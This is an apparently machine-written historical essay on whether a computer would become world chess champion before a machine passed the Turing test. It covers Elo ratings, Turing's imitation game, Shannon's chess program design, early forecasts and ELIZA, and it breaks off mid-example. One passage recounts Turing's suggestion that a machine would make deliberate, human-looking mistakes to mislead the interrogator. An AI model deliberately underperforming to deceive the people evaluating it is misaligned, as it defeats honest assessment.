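# Whether a computer would become world chess champion before a machine passed the Turing test

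## The two milestones and what counts as reaching them

Since the 1940s, people have treated beating the best human chess player and passing the Turing test as milestones for computers. In the Turing test, a human questioner communicates only by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. For half a century, forecasters predicted when each milestone would be reached. They disagreed about which would come first, and some thought a machine could not reach one without the other.

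On the usual reading, chess came first. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue won a six-game match against Garry Kasparov, the reigning champion. The first strong claim that a machine had passed the three-party Turing test came in 2025. In that test, a questioner talks with a machine and a person in the same session and must say which is which. But the order depends on what "champion" and "pass" mean. No computer has ever held the world championship title, so anyone who requires the title and accepts the 2025 claim must conclude that the Turing test came first.

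### Three readings of "world chess champion"

The narrowest reading requires the computer to hold the official title, which Deep Blue never did. In *Brave New Chess World*, an article from the month of the match, Chabris pointed out that Kasparov was still champion because the title he had held since 1985 was not at stake. Kasparov called on Deep Blue to enter the candidates tournament, which selects the challenger, and then to play a championship match. Chabris doubted that this would happen, because computers had already reached the same level in backgammon and checkers but had not been allowed to play for the world title in either game.

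Chess players had long assumed that a computer could not officially become world champion. In *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), a thread on the early internet discussion group rec.games.chess, Matthew Phelps wrote that there were no computer grandmasters because the international chess federation, FIDE, did not allow computers to hold its titles. Robert Hyatt, a chess programmer at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, added that FIDE would not sanction a title match against a computer.

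That claim comes from two well-informed posters, and FIDE's written rules are narrower. A 1993 clause in FIDE's *Playing Rules for Computers* limits computers in human tournaments to special computer prizes, but the rules do not mention titles. An older set of title regulations in FIDE's *Handbook* excludes games against computers from those that count towards a player's title. This stops a human from earning a title against a machine but does not address whether a machine is eligible for one. FIDE's online handbook still lists regulations for play with computers, next to title regulations in force since 1 January 2024, but these are only index headings and do not confirm the current wording on computers and titles.

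Most people who forecast a computer champion meant something looser, that a computer would beat the reigning champion. Even this needs more detail than forecasters usually gave. Jay Whitley asked the group in what year a program would be able to "defeat the human World Champion", copying the question word for word from a 1989 survey of 43 experts. Don Wedding immediately asked whether "defeat" meant a match or a single game, and gave 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match. Hyatt, who had taken part in the survey, had to explain that they had meant a match.

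A match also needs the champion's consent. In the same thread, Paul Rubin answered "never" because he thought a champion who had already lost one game and could see the machines improving would have no reason to accept. Another poster suggested money as a reason. If reaching the milestone requires a match, a machine could be far stronger than any human and still not qualify.

Under the remaining reading, the computer reaches the milestone if it is stronger than every human player, whether or not it has won the title or the match. Judging this requires a measure of strength.

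### Elo ratings

Chess has such a measure in the Elo rating, a number for each player from which one can compute the expected score between any two. A win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Suppose A is rated 2800 and B is rated 2600. The exponent is −200/400, or −0.5. Ten to that power is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76, so A's expected score is about 76%. Only the difference in ratings matters, so a player rated 1500 has the same expected score against one rated 1300. A 400-point lead gives an expected score of 10/11, or about 91%.

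An expected score counts a draw as half a point, so it can differ from the probability of winning. A player who scores 76 points from 100 games may have won 76 and lost 24, or won 52 and drawn 48. After each game, the rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score, and K is a constant that sets the size of the change. If K is 10, a player with an expected score of 0.76 gains 2.4 rating points for a win and loses 7.6 for a defeat.

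The formula shows how much the readings differ. Hyatt thought in 1993 that the best programs were no more than 200 to 300 points below Kasparov, and that several of them would expect to win at least one game out of twenty against him. A player that far behind has an expected score of 15% to 24%, or roughly three to five points out of twenty. That score may well include a win, but it is far too low to win the match.

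Winning a match also does not settle who is stronger. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½, with two wins, three draws and a loss. That is a score of 58%, which corresponds to a lead of about 58 rating points. With so few games, the standard error is about 14 percentage points. Within one standard error either way, Deep Blue could have been anywhere from about 40 rating points weaker than Kasparov to nearly 170 points stronger.

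Ratings can compare players only if they have played each other or have opponents in common. If chess engines (programs that only choose chess moves) play nobody but each other, their ratings are on a separate scale, and an engine's 3000 cannot be compared directly with a human's 2800.

### The imitation game

The Turing test comes from a three-person game that Turing (1950) called the imitation game. He proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss.

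Three people play the first version of Turing's imitation game. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y. C questions them and must decide which is the man and which is the woman. They type their answers, ideally over a teleprinter, so that C can't judge by their voices. A tries to make C decide wrongly and may lie. In Turing's example, he says his hair is shingled, with strands nine inches long. B tries to help C. Turing thought truthful answers were probably her best strategy, though saying that she is the woman doesn't help, since A can type the same thing.

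Then a machine takes A's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between a man and a woman. Taken literally, this means playing many games between a man and a woman, and many between a machine and a human, then comparing the share of wrong verdicts. The machine succeeds if its share is at least as high as the man's, so it does not have to fool everyone.

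Scholars dispute how much of this Turing meant. Jack Copeland, introducing Turing's paper in a 2004 edition, holds that the man-woman game is part of the scoring. Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, calls it irrelevant in The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950*. He argues that a man who wins the game has not become a woman, whereas Turing's point was that imitated intelligence is as good as the real thing. Hodges's objection to the analogy is fair, but it does not address the scoring, where the wording of the 1950 question favours Copeland.

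A few commentators have concluded that the machine must impersonate a woman. Copeland thinks this unlikely, because later in the same paper Turing has a man take the part of B.

The interrogator may raise any subject, including chess. One of Turing's sample questions presents a simple endgame, and the answer, given after fifteen seconds, is a rook move that gives mate. Another is a request to add 34957 and 70764, and the reply, given after half a minute, is 105621, which is 100 too low. To pass, a machine may need to hide what it does well. Turing's earliest sketch of the test, from 1948, was about chess.

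Turing changed the arrangement again in 1952. In Turing and Braithwaite (1952), *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, a BBC radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, a jury replaces the single interrogator and questions one contestant at a time. Each jury judges "quite a number of times", and the contestant is sometimes a man, since otherwise a jury could answer "machine" every time and always be right. The machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jury. Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who has studied the scripts, reports in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that Turing let the jury ask anything and the machine use "all sorts of tricks" to seem human.

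A 50% score means different things in the two formats. In the three-party test, the machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picks it as the human. The interrogator must choose between the machine and a person, so random guessing would give a win rate of 50%. A test with a single contestant has no such fixed baseline. If a jury accepts only 70% of real people as human, a machine it accepts half the time is still doing worse than a person.

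### What a test has to fix

Turing's descriptions leave many details of the test unspecified, and experimenters have filled them in differently. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, reviewed earlier attempts before running their own. Most of the disagreement about results is due to a few differences in how the test is set up.

Turing set no time limit for the game. The familiar five minutes come from a forecast in his 1950 paper, not from the rules of the game. Organisers have allowed between two and 25 minutes. In a three-party game the interrogator must divide the time between two conversations, so five minutes leaves about two and a half for each, and a machine can use up part of that by writing long replies. When Temtsin and colleagues removed the limit, games against a machine lasted about 14 minutes on average and man-woman games about 24.

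The choice of interrogators also matters. In 1950 Turing wrote of an "average interrogator", and in 1952 he said that the jury should not be expert about machines. Temtsin and colleagues followed Turing in keeping computer scientists and philosophers out of their machine games, but a pass under those conditions does not show that the machine would pass if questioned by someone who knows its usual failings.

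There is also no agreed pass mark. In the same 1950 forecast, Turing gave the average interrogator no more than a 70% chance of being right, and some organisers have turned this into a rule that a machine passes if 30% of verdicts are wrong. Others require 50%, the level of chance. On Copeland's reading, the mark is the rate of wrong verdicts in the man-woman game. Interrogators in the Temtsin experiment were right in 16 of 37 such games, or 43%, so a machine would have had to produce wrong verdicts about 57% of the time. With so few games that figure is imprecise, and the data are compatible with a mark of 50%. The experiment is not an independent check on Copeland's reading, since his colleague Proudfoot co-wrote the paper, and the paper thanks Copeland for contributing to its interpretation. A machine that produces 40% wrong verdicts passes by the lowest of these marks and fails by the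 others.

Finally, a test must specify which humans the machine competes against. Turing's B tries to help the interrogator. In *Human or Not?*, a large online game with two-minute chats, people could pretend to be chatbots, so some wrong verdicts reflect human acting rather than machine skill. The character the machine plays similarly affects the verdict. An interrogator will expect less general knowledge and overlook more mistakes from a supposed thirteen-year-old writing in a foreign language than from an adult native speaker.

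### Resolution criteria

A forecast of which event will happen first needs a resolution criterion, a stated rule for judging the forecast true or false, for each event. Both are needed even though the first event settles the question. To say in 1997 that chess had come first, one had to know that no machine had already passed the Turing test, and that depends on what counts as a pass. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that began in 1991, gave a bronze medal to the best entrant whether or not it had passed. If the milestone had been defined as winning a Turing test competition, a machine would have reached it six years before the chess milestone.

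| Chess criterion | Conversation criterion | Which came first |
|---|---|---|
| Beats the reigning champion in a match | Wins at least half of its three-party games | Chess: 1997, against a disputed claim in 2025 |
| Holds the official title | Wins at least half of its three-party games | Conversation, if one accepts the 2025 claim |
| Beats the reigning champion in a match | Wins a Turing test competition | Conversation: 1991, against 1997 |
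| Holds the official title | Matches the error rate of the man-woman game | Undecided: no machine has demonstrably done either |

Steven Edwards, a contributor to the 1993 thread, had bet money that a program would reach world champion status by the end of 1995, "either by rating or by defeating the human champion in a match". The rating clause meant he could win the bet even if the champion refused to play. His post didn't specify which rating list would count or how long the match had to be.

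A bet on the Turing test would need a longer set of terms to be as explicit as one on chess. It might require the machine to win at least 50% of several hundred three-party games, each lasting at least half an hour. The interrogators would have no special knowledge of computers, and the human witnesses would be adults trying to help the interrogators.

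## 1941 to 1953: Turing and Shannon on chess and conversation

Both milestones go back to a small group of mathematicians, including Alan Turing, who worked on codebreaking and early computers in the 1940s. During the Second World War, Turing often discussed mechanising chess with a younger colleague, Donald Michie, at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre. Copeland (2004) reports in *The Essential Turing* that Turing was thinking about machine intelligence by 1941 at the latest and circulated a typescript on it among his colleagues. The typescript is lost. The account of the chess discussions comes from interviews Michie gave in the 1990s, about fifty years later.

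Michie remembered Turing describing how a machine could solve problems by searching through possible solutions, with rules of thumb to narrow the search. Copeland thinks the idea probably owed something to the bombe, a codebreaking machine that Turing had largely designed. The bombe ran through possible settings of the German Enigma cipher machine, much as a chess machine would search through positions, and stopped at the few settings worth checking by hand.

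After the war Turing joined the National Physical Laboratory in London to design a computer. In his 1945 report on the design he asked "Can the machine play chess?" and thought it could probably be made to play "very good chess". No computer of this kind ran a program until June 1948.

### The paper chess machine

In 1948 Turing wrote a second report for the laboratory, *Intelligent Machinery*, which compared several tasks for trying out machine intelligence. He wrote that learning languages would be "the most impressive", but it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and movement to be feasible. In *Can machines think?*, Gonçalves takes this to be why Turing kept to chess at that stage.

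Turing's report ends with an experiment in which a judge plays chess against an unseen opponent. The opponent is either an ordinary player or someone working a "paper machine", a set of written rules that a person follows with pencil and paper, without using any judgement. The judge has to say which. Turing wanted both the judge and the ordinary player to be rather poor at chess, and he said he had already tried a less tidy version of the experiment.

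Turing's 1948 chess experiment and his 1950 imitation game both have a hidden opponent and a human judge, but in the 1948 experiment the players exchanged only chess moves. The paper machine did not have to win. The human players were poor, so winning every game would have made it easy to identify.

Turing also wrote a fuller chess program, but he had no computer that could run it, so he worked through its moves by hand. Martín Stezano, writing for History.com, dates this work to 1948–1950. In 1952 Turing played the program against Alick Glennie, a young computer scientist, and the program lost. By then a chess program had run on a computer. According to Copeland, Dietrich Prinz wrote it in 1951 for the machine at Manchester University, where Turing had moved in 1948. Christopher Strachey, a schoolmaster who wrote to Turing after hearing him on the radio, had a draughts program playing complete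 games on a Manchester computer by the summer of 1952.

### Shannon's design for a chess program

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published the first detailed design for a chess program in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950). He had met Turing there in 1943, during Turing's wartime visit to the United States. Shannon hoped that solving chess would help with harder problems, including translation between languages. He started with chess because it has exact rules and a definite goal, and is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. He also noted that people generally believe skilful play requires thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to accept mechanised thinking or to narrow what they meant by thinking.

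Shannon aimed for a "tolerably good game", perhaps at the level of a good human player. His 1950 paper, "Programming a Computer for Playing Chess", contains no forecast of a machine champion.

A computer could in principle play perfectly by following every possible line to the end of the game and working backwards, but Shannon showed that this would take far too long. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by White and one by Black give 30 × 30, or roughly 10^3, possibilities. If a game lasts 40 moves on each side, there are about (10^3)^40, or 10^120, possible continuations. Shannon wrote that a machine checking one of these every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move, though his figures give about 3 × 10^106 years.

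The machine therefore has to stop early and estimate who is ahead. For this it needs an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position without looking further ahead. For a position P, Shannon's example can be written as

f(P) = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5w + 0.1m

Each small letter on the right stands for White's total minus Black's. The letters k, q, r, b, n and p stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, and the formula makes a queen worth nine pawns and a rook five. The letter w stands for weak pawns, which are doubled (two on the same file), backward (left behind by their neighbours) or isolated (with no friendly pawn on the next file). A pawn with two of these weaknesses counts twice. The letter m stands for the number of legal moves. The king is worth 200 only so that checkmate outweighs everything else.

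Suppose White has a rook where Black has a knight, one more doubled pawn than Black, and six more legal moves. The score is 5 − 3 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 2.1, so White is ahead by about two pawns. Shannon called the coefficients 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates and offered the formula only as an illustration.

To choose a move, the machine combines these scores by minimax search, which looks ahead and assumes that White will try to maximize the score and Black to minimize it. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each.

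| White's move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Score after reply 3 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | +3 | +5 | +1 |
| Second | −7 | +9 | +2 | −7 |
| Third | −6 | 0 | +4 | −6 |

The lowest score for each of White's moves is Shannon's. The other six numbers are arbitrary, and any values above the lowest score for the same move would lead to the same choice. White's second move could lead to +9, but only if Black makes a mistake. Black's best reply brings the score down to −7. White compares the three lowest scores and plays the first move, which guarantees at least +1. To look further ahead, the machine scores the positions at the end of each line and works back to the current position, taking the lowest score wherever Black chooses and the highest wherever White does.

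Shannon described two ways of deciding which lines of play to examine. His type A strategy examines every legal move for both sides to a fixed depth. Programmers now measure depth in plies, each being one move by one player. Three moves by each side, or six plies, produce about 10^9 positions. Even at a microsecond per position, which Shannon considered very optimistic, the machine would take more than 16 minutes over each move.

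It would also play badly, because a search to a fixed depth can end in the middle of an exchange. If the last move examined is White's queen capturing Black's, the formula shows White a queen ahead, although Black is about to recapture. The score is useful only in what Shannon called "quiescent" positions, where no exchange is in progress.

Shannon's type B strategy deals with both problems. The machine follows each line until one function finds that the position is stable, going at least two moves deep and at most about ten. Another function selects the moves worth examining, giving priority to checks, captures and attacks, and becomes stricter as the line gets longer. Shannon based the strategy on the way people play. He cited an experiment in which the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud while choosing a move. One master considered 16 lines and 44 positions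 in all, where a type A machine looking three moves ahead would consider a billion.

But selection can throw out the right move. A move that leaves a piece open to capture looks bad, yet may be very strong if the opponent can't safely take the piece. A type A machine would at least examine it. Alpha-beta search, a later technique, reduced the computation needed for a full search by skipping moves that cannot change the result.

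Shannon favoured some selection, but he didn't think a program had to copy a human player. Computers were fast and accurate but poor at recognising patterns, so he expected them to rely more on calculation than people do. He thought the main weakness of his design was that the machine would not learn from its mistakes. It could improve only if someone improved the program, and the methods he had thought of for automating this did not seem very practical.

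### From chess to conversation

Very little of this design applies to conversation. A chess program can list the legal moves and score the positions they lead to, but there is no list of acceptable replies to a question, and the only score is the interrogator's verdict at the end.

Turing nevertheless made conversation his test in 1950. Gonçalves attributes the change to two disputes Turing had the year before. In October 1949 he debated minds and computing machines at Manchester, where his opponents included Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher. In a 1958 book, Polanyi recalled Turing's contribution and wrote that a machine could play a routine game of chess, as it could perform any art whose rules people can specify. Gonçalves concludes that Turing learned from Polanyi that chess would not impress philosophers. This is plausible, but it assumes that Polanyi had already made the point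 about chess in the 1949 discussion.

There is better evidence for the influence of Geoffrey Jefferson, the neurosurgeon who later joined Turing on the radio. In a lecture in June 1949, Jefferson said that he would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing marked this passage in pencil in his copy of the lecture. He also marked one on Descartes's proposal to tell people from machines by questioning them. In the 1950 paper, Turing quotes Jefferson's demand and replies with an imagined oral examination in which a machine defends its choice of words in a sonnet.

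Jefferson and Polanyi may only have given Turing the last reason he needed to choose conversation, since in 1948 he had already ranked languages above chess for impressiveness. He still considered chess a possible starting point for research. At the end of the 1950 paper, he says that many people would begin with "a very abstract activity, like the playing of chess", while others would give a machine good sense organs and teach it English as one teaches a child. He did not know which was right and recommended trying both.

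### Turing's dates

Turing gave dates for progress in machine conversation, but his 1950 paper gave none for a machine chess champion, and neither did Shannon's chess paper. In November 1946 the *Daily Telegraph* reported Turing's earliest dated prediction, that people would one day, "possibly in 30 years", find it as easy to ask a machine a question as to ask a person. That would be 1976, though a machine could be easy to question without passing for human.

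Turing's 1950 forecast is much more exact. He predicted that in about fifty years, or by around 2000, an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning, and so would be wrong at least 30% of the time. Copeland notes that some commentators have reversed the figure and say Turing predicted that machines would deceive the interrogator 70% of the time.

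Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views, but he did check whether the project was feasible. He thought a program for the imitation game would need no more than about 10^9 binary digits of storage, against about 165,000 in the Manchester computer. He expected engineers to supply the storage and saw programming as the main problem. He wrote about a thousand digits a day, and at that rate sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they never had to throw any work away (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 is about 1.1 billion). He took the fifty years as given and worked out the staff, so the calculation doesn't explain why he chose that date. He wanted a faster method, so he proposed writing a simpler program that could learn as a child does.

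The 70% figure is a prediction of how well machines would do by a certain date, not a pass mark. If the test's standard is the rate of wrong verdicts in the man-woman game, a machine could fulfil the forecast and still fail. Turing wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment, which may have encouraged later organisers to adopt 30% as a threshold. But an experiment with that threshold only tests his forecast.

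In a radio talk in May 1951, Turing kept the same date but described a stronger result. He thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer typed questions so well that it would be "extremely difficult to guess" whether the answers came from a man or a machine.

In the BBC discussion of January 1952, Max Newman said he would like to attend a match between a man and a machine, and perhaps make up some of the questions. He supposed this was a long way off if the machine was "to stand any chance with no questions barred". Turing agreed: "at least 100 years, I should say."

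Copeland thinks this second date refers to a more substantial success, and that Turing expected at least a century to pass before a machine caused as many wrong verdicts as a man imitating a woman. On this reading the dates are consistent, with 30% wrong verdicts by about 2000 and the full standard no earlier than 2052. However, the man-woman game does not come up in the exchange Copeland quotes. Newman asked when a machine would have any chance at all. Taken literally, that is a lower standard than 30%, which makes the two dates harder to reconcile.

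A better explanation is that the two men had a harder test in mind. The 1950 forecast assumes an average interrogator who has five minutes to ask questions. Newman was a mathematician who had started the Manchester computer project, and he was proposing to set questions himself. Neither man mentioned a time limit. A machine might deceive three in ten members of the public for five minutes and still have no chance against Newman over an afternoon. Allowing every question would make less difference, because the 1950 game already allowed almost any subject.

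Turing's 1951 talk counts against this explanation. He didn't mention five minutes of questioning or average interrogators, yet he still put near-indistinguishable answers at the end of the century. Only eight months later, he told Newman it would take at least 100 years. He may have become more pessimistic in between, or he may have been answering Newman casually. The 1950 and 1952 dates are consistent if they refer to tests of different difficulty, but Turing did not say that he meant this.

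### Whether the test includes chess

The endgame in the 1950 paper's sample dialogue suggests how much chess the test might require. The interrogator has only a king, at K1. The witness has a king at K6 and a rook at R1. Asked for a move, the witness answers "R-R8 mate".

In this older notation, each player counts rows from their own side of the board. If the witness is White, the interrogator's king is on e8 in modern notation, and the witness has a king on e6 and a rook on a1 or h1. R1 could mean either corner, and both work. The rook moves to the far end of its file, a8 or h8, and gives check along the back row. The black king can't escape because the rook controls that row and the white king guards d7, e7 and f7, the only other squares it could reach. Black has no other piece to block the check or capture the rook, so it is checkmate.

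The chess problem in Turing's dialogue is one for beginners. Shannon describes a device that the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built in 1914 to play this ending, king and rook against king, and to force mate against any defence. A machine could therefore play the chess in the dialogue 36 years before Turing's paper, but it could not have understood the question in English or dealt with the earlier requests for a sonnet and a sum.

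Being able to play chess is not a precondition for passing the test, even though the interrogator may ask about chess. The witness is free to decline, as it does in the dialogue when asked for a sonnet: "Count me out on this one. I never could write poetry." Many adults don't play chess, so a machine could plausibly say that it doesn't either.

Declining to play would not work forever, because an interrogator with enough time could explain a small game and ask the witness to try it. A witness that could never learn anything would look suspicious. The test may therefore require some ability to learn a game, but only as well as an ordinary person would. Five minutes is too short to play a normal game of chess by typed messages, let alone to establish whether the witness could beat the world champion.

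Playing chess at champion level would risk exposing the machine. Turing considered the objection that an interrogator could identify a machine by its perfect arithmetic, and replied that the machine would deliberately make mistakes "in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". It would have to do the same in chess, and its mistakes would have to look human. An amateur might well overlook a knight's attack on two pieces at once, but a machine that played twenty perfect moves and then gave away its queen for nothing would probably not pass for an amateur.

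## 1956 to 1979: the belief that champion chess needs general intelligence

Between the 1950s and the 1970s, some researchers came to believe that a machine could not beat the best human chess players unless it had general intelligence, the ability to handle many different kinds of task. Such a machine could presumably also hold a conversation, so if they were right, a computer could not become world champion long before a machine passed the Turing test. A machine could still pass the test without playing chess well.

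### From the size of the game to general intelligence

The case for this claim has four premises, which different people supplied:

1. A computer cannot examine every possible continuation of a chess game.
2. Chess masters play very well although they examine only a few dozen positions before a move.
3. A computer can therefore match a master only by choosing what to examine in the way a master does.
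4. The abilities behind that choice, such as seeing what matters in a situation, are general ones, and a program that had them could do much else.

If all four are true, any program that can beat the champion will be generally intelligent.

Shannon's estimate of 10^120 continuations supports the point about computers, and the 44 positions that de Groot's master considered support the point about masters. Herbert Simon, an American researcher who studied human and machine problem-solving, argued in a co-written paper that grandmasters succeed through highly selective search guided by rules of thumb, not through feats of memory or insight. If so, a master's skill is already something like a program, and a programmer could try to write it down.

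Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw developed a chess program called NSS in the late 1950s, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*. In a 1958 paper on chess programs, they suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have got to the heart of human intellectual activity.

That is a weaker claim than the fourth premise. The builders of a chess program might learn a great deal about thinking even if the program could only choose chess moves. A program could select moves exactly as a grandmaster does and still be unable to talk about the weather, because nobody had programmed it to use language. Champion chess would lead to conversation only if the general ability were in the program, and not just in what its builders had learned.

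The two versions differ on which milestone could come first. If chess only teaches researchers how thinking works, a chess champion could come first, and conversation would follow once they had applied what they learned. If the champion program must itself be generally intelligent, chess could come first only slightly, because a machine that can converse may need more work before it can pass for human. Conversation could also come much earlier than chess, since a machine might be generally intelligent and play chess no better than most people.

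### Ten-year forecasts and Levy's bet

Simon and Newell also made the best-known forecast of the period. In a 1958 article on problem-solving, they wrote that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition" (quoted in Sullivan, 1997, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a mailing-list post). Chess Programming Wiki dates the prediction to 1957, so the deadline was 1967 or 1968, depending on the date used.

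They also predicted that within the same ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. They made no prediction about conversation, so they did not forecast whether a computer would become chess champion before a machine passed the Turing test. The shared deadline fits the belief that a single advance in understanding thought would bring all four results, but four unrelated programs would also have satisfied the predictions.

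The clause about the rules suggests that Simon and Newell had the official title in mind. It also meant, perhaps unintentionally, that the prediction could not fail if the chess authorities excluded computers, however badly computers played. But the obstacle in 1968 was playing strength rather than exclusion, as no program was anywhere near the champion's level. Five months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Sullivan thought the prediction had arguably come true after 39 years, though the computer did not hold the title.

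By 1968 the optimists had chosen an easier target. That year Donald Michie, who had discussed chess machines with Turing at Bletchley Park, invited the chess player David Levy to an artificial intelligence workshop in Edinburgh. Levy beat John McCarthy there in a friendly game. McCarthy had helped organise the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *David Levy*, McCarthy admitted that Levy could beat him but predicted that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy bet McCarthy £500 that no program would do so in a match.

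The total later more than doubled when Michie, Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Ed Kozdrowicki of the University of California joined McCarthy's side. Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating the program Chess 4.7 in Toronto. In a letter to a computer chess newsletter the following February, he reported that three of his opponents had paid promptly and that Kozdrowicki had not paid.

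Levy became an International Master, the rank below grandmaster, in 1969. He was a strong player but far from a world champion. Simon and Newell had predicted that a computer would overtake every human player within ten years. McCarthy and his partners later predicted that one would overtake Levy within ten years, but none did in that time.

These failures made it easier to believe that chess needed something programs lacked. In 1973 Levy doubted that a program would become even an International Master before 2000, citing the lack of conceptual progress. His reasoning depends on the third premise, because if programs must choose moves as masters do, they can't improve much until someone works out how masters do it. Conceptual progress matters less if programs can improve by searching faster. Levy won a second bet in 1984, but in 1989 the program Deep Thought beat him four games to none.

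Another of Levy's bets had already counted against the third premise. It concerned the ending of king, rook and pawn against king and rook. In 1974 Levy bet the programmers of the chess program CHAOS $100 that they could not make a computer play this ending correctly for both sides within a year. They paid him a year later, admitting that they had not even been able to start. In 1977 he made a similar bet with Vladimir Arlazarov, who worked on the Soviet program Kaissa, staking a case of Scotch against Arlazarov's case of vodka. About a year later, Levy learned that he had lost.

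Ken Thompson, an American programmer, heard Levy dismiss computer endgames in 1974 and worked out the same evening why the problem was solvable. A program could build a table in advance with the right answer for every position, then look up the answer during the game instead of looking ahead. Five pieces can stand on 64 squares in at most 64^5 ways, or about 1.07 billion, and counting each arrangement once for either side to move gives 2.1 billion. To fill in the table, a program starts from positions where the result is known and works backwards. A program that only looks up the next move can play the ending however long the win takes, which answers Levy's objection that the ending took too many moves to calculate.

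With a table like this, a machine can play the ending perfectly without any of a master's judgement. So by 1978 a machine could correctly play an ending that strong players considered difficult, by a method no human would use. But the table covers only five pieces, so it did not show that a program could play a whole game, which starts with 32, without judgement.

### A program that would rather talk about poetry

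A year later, Douglas Hofstadter made a strong form of the claim that champion chess needs general intelligence. One chapter of his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a popular work on logic, minds and machines, ends with ten questions about artificial intelligence and his speculative answers. One question was whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone. Hofstadter answered no. He wrote that some programs might be able to beat anyone at chess, but they would not be only chess programs. They would be generally intelligent and as temperamental as people. If asked to play, such a program might reply, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

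Hofstadter thought real intelligence depends on an overview, the ability to "jump out of the system" and consider it from outside. A person playing a repetitive game, for example, notices the repetition and may decide to stop. Hofstadter thought that once a program had this ability, its makers could no longer confine it to one subject. This argument does not rely on the number of possible continuations in a chess game. He described his answers as personal opinions that might change.

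In Hofstadter's example, the program already speaks English, has preferences and can propose a topic. It has much of what it would need to pass the Turing test, so a computer could not become chess champion long before a machine passed the test. The example also creates a problem for anyone who requires the computer to beat the human champion in a match. In the 1993 newsgroup thread, Paul Rubin worried that a human champion would refuse to play, but Hofstadter's program might be the one to refuse. It could still be the strongest player in the world, but this would be hard to show if it never played.

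### The premise that failed

Computers still cannot examine every continuation, and masters still examine few positions. The mistake was to conclude from this that a computer must choose moves as a master does. It can also rely on sheer calculation, as in Shannon's type A strategy. That strategy was too slow and crude on the computers of 1950, but Shannon had not shown that it would remain so on faster machines with better methods.

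Chess Programming Wiki credits Simon and Newell with inventing one of those methods, alpha-beta search, which McCarthy, Arthur Samuel and Alexander Brudno also invented independently. McCarthy later wrote that chess programs capture some human abilities but "rely on the limited effective branching of the chess move tree". In other words, a program can discard so many moves that the number of lines grows slowly, and a fast computer can look a long way ahead.

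Hofstadter made the same mistake in another form by assuming that champion chess takes real intelligence, though his argument did not rely on search being impossible. He also claimed that a program with a human-like overview would be good at many things. That could still be true, since Deep Blue had no such overview and so did not test the claim.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, came to a similar conclusion in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. Writing after Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue in 1996, he thought events had "thoroughly disproved" Hofstadter's prediction. Deep Blue could only produce the next move. It could not talk about poetry, or even answer simple questions about chess, such as what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one (it can't, because bishops move diagonally).

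Davis was, strictly speaking, early, because Hofstadter had written about programs that can beat anyone, and Deep Blue had just lost to Kasparov. Davis expected that to change soon, perhaps with a little more speed and a few better search methods, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov the next year.

Davis thought, though, that the 1996 match had proved Hofstadter right in what he called a deeper sense. Kasparov won because he could step outside the game, find where Deep Blue was weak and exploit it. That evidence no longer held once Kasparov lost the rematch. Davis had allowed for this, adding that even if a later program overcame the human advantage within a chess match, a reasoner able to abstract would still be far more creative and adaptable than one that could not. This may well be right, but the claim is now about abilities outside chess, so no chess result could count against it.

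Hofstadter changed his mind about chess. In February 1996 he told a reporter, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that a machine could bypass deep thinking just as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. He now ranked chess below music and literature, which he thought needed emotional depth. He had narrowed his idea of thinking, which was one of the two reactions Shannon had expected in 1950. In 2007 he said he would not have predicted that "a rather boring kind of chess program architecture" would defeat the champion.

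### How ELIZA produced its replies

While chess programs were still too weak to beat Levy, much simpler programs were already taking part in typed conversations. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote the most famous of them, ELIZA. In *ELIZA* (1966), he explained how the program worked so that readers would stop being impressed by it. He wrote that once a programmer explains such a program, "its magic crumbles away", leaving a collection of procedures that the observer could have written.

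ELIZA looks for keywords. It reads the user's sentence from left to right and checks each word against a dictionary, in which some keywords rank above others. Each keyword has one or more decomposition rules, which split the sentence into parts, and each of these has reassembly rules, which build a reply from the parts. Weizenbaum's example is the sentence "It seems that you hate me". One decomposition rule for the keyword "you" is

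(0 YOU 0 ME)

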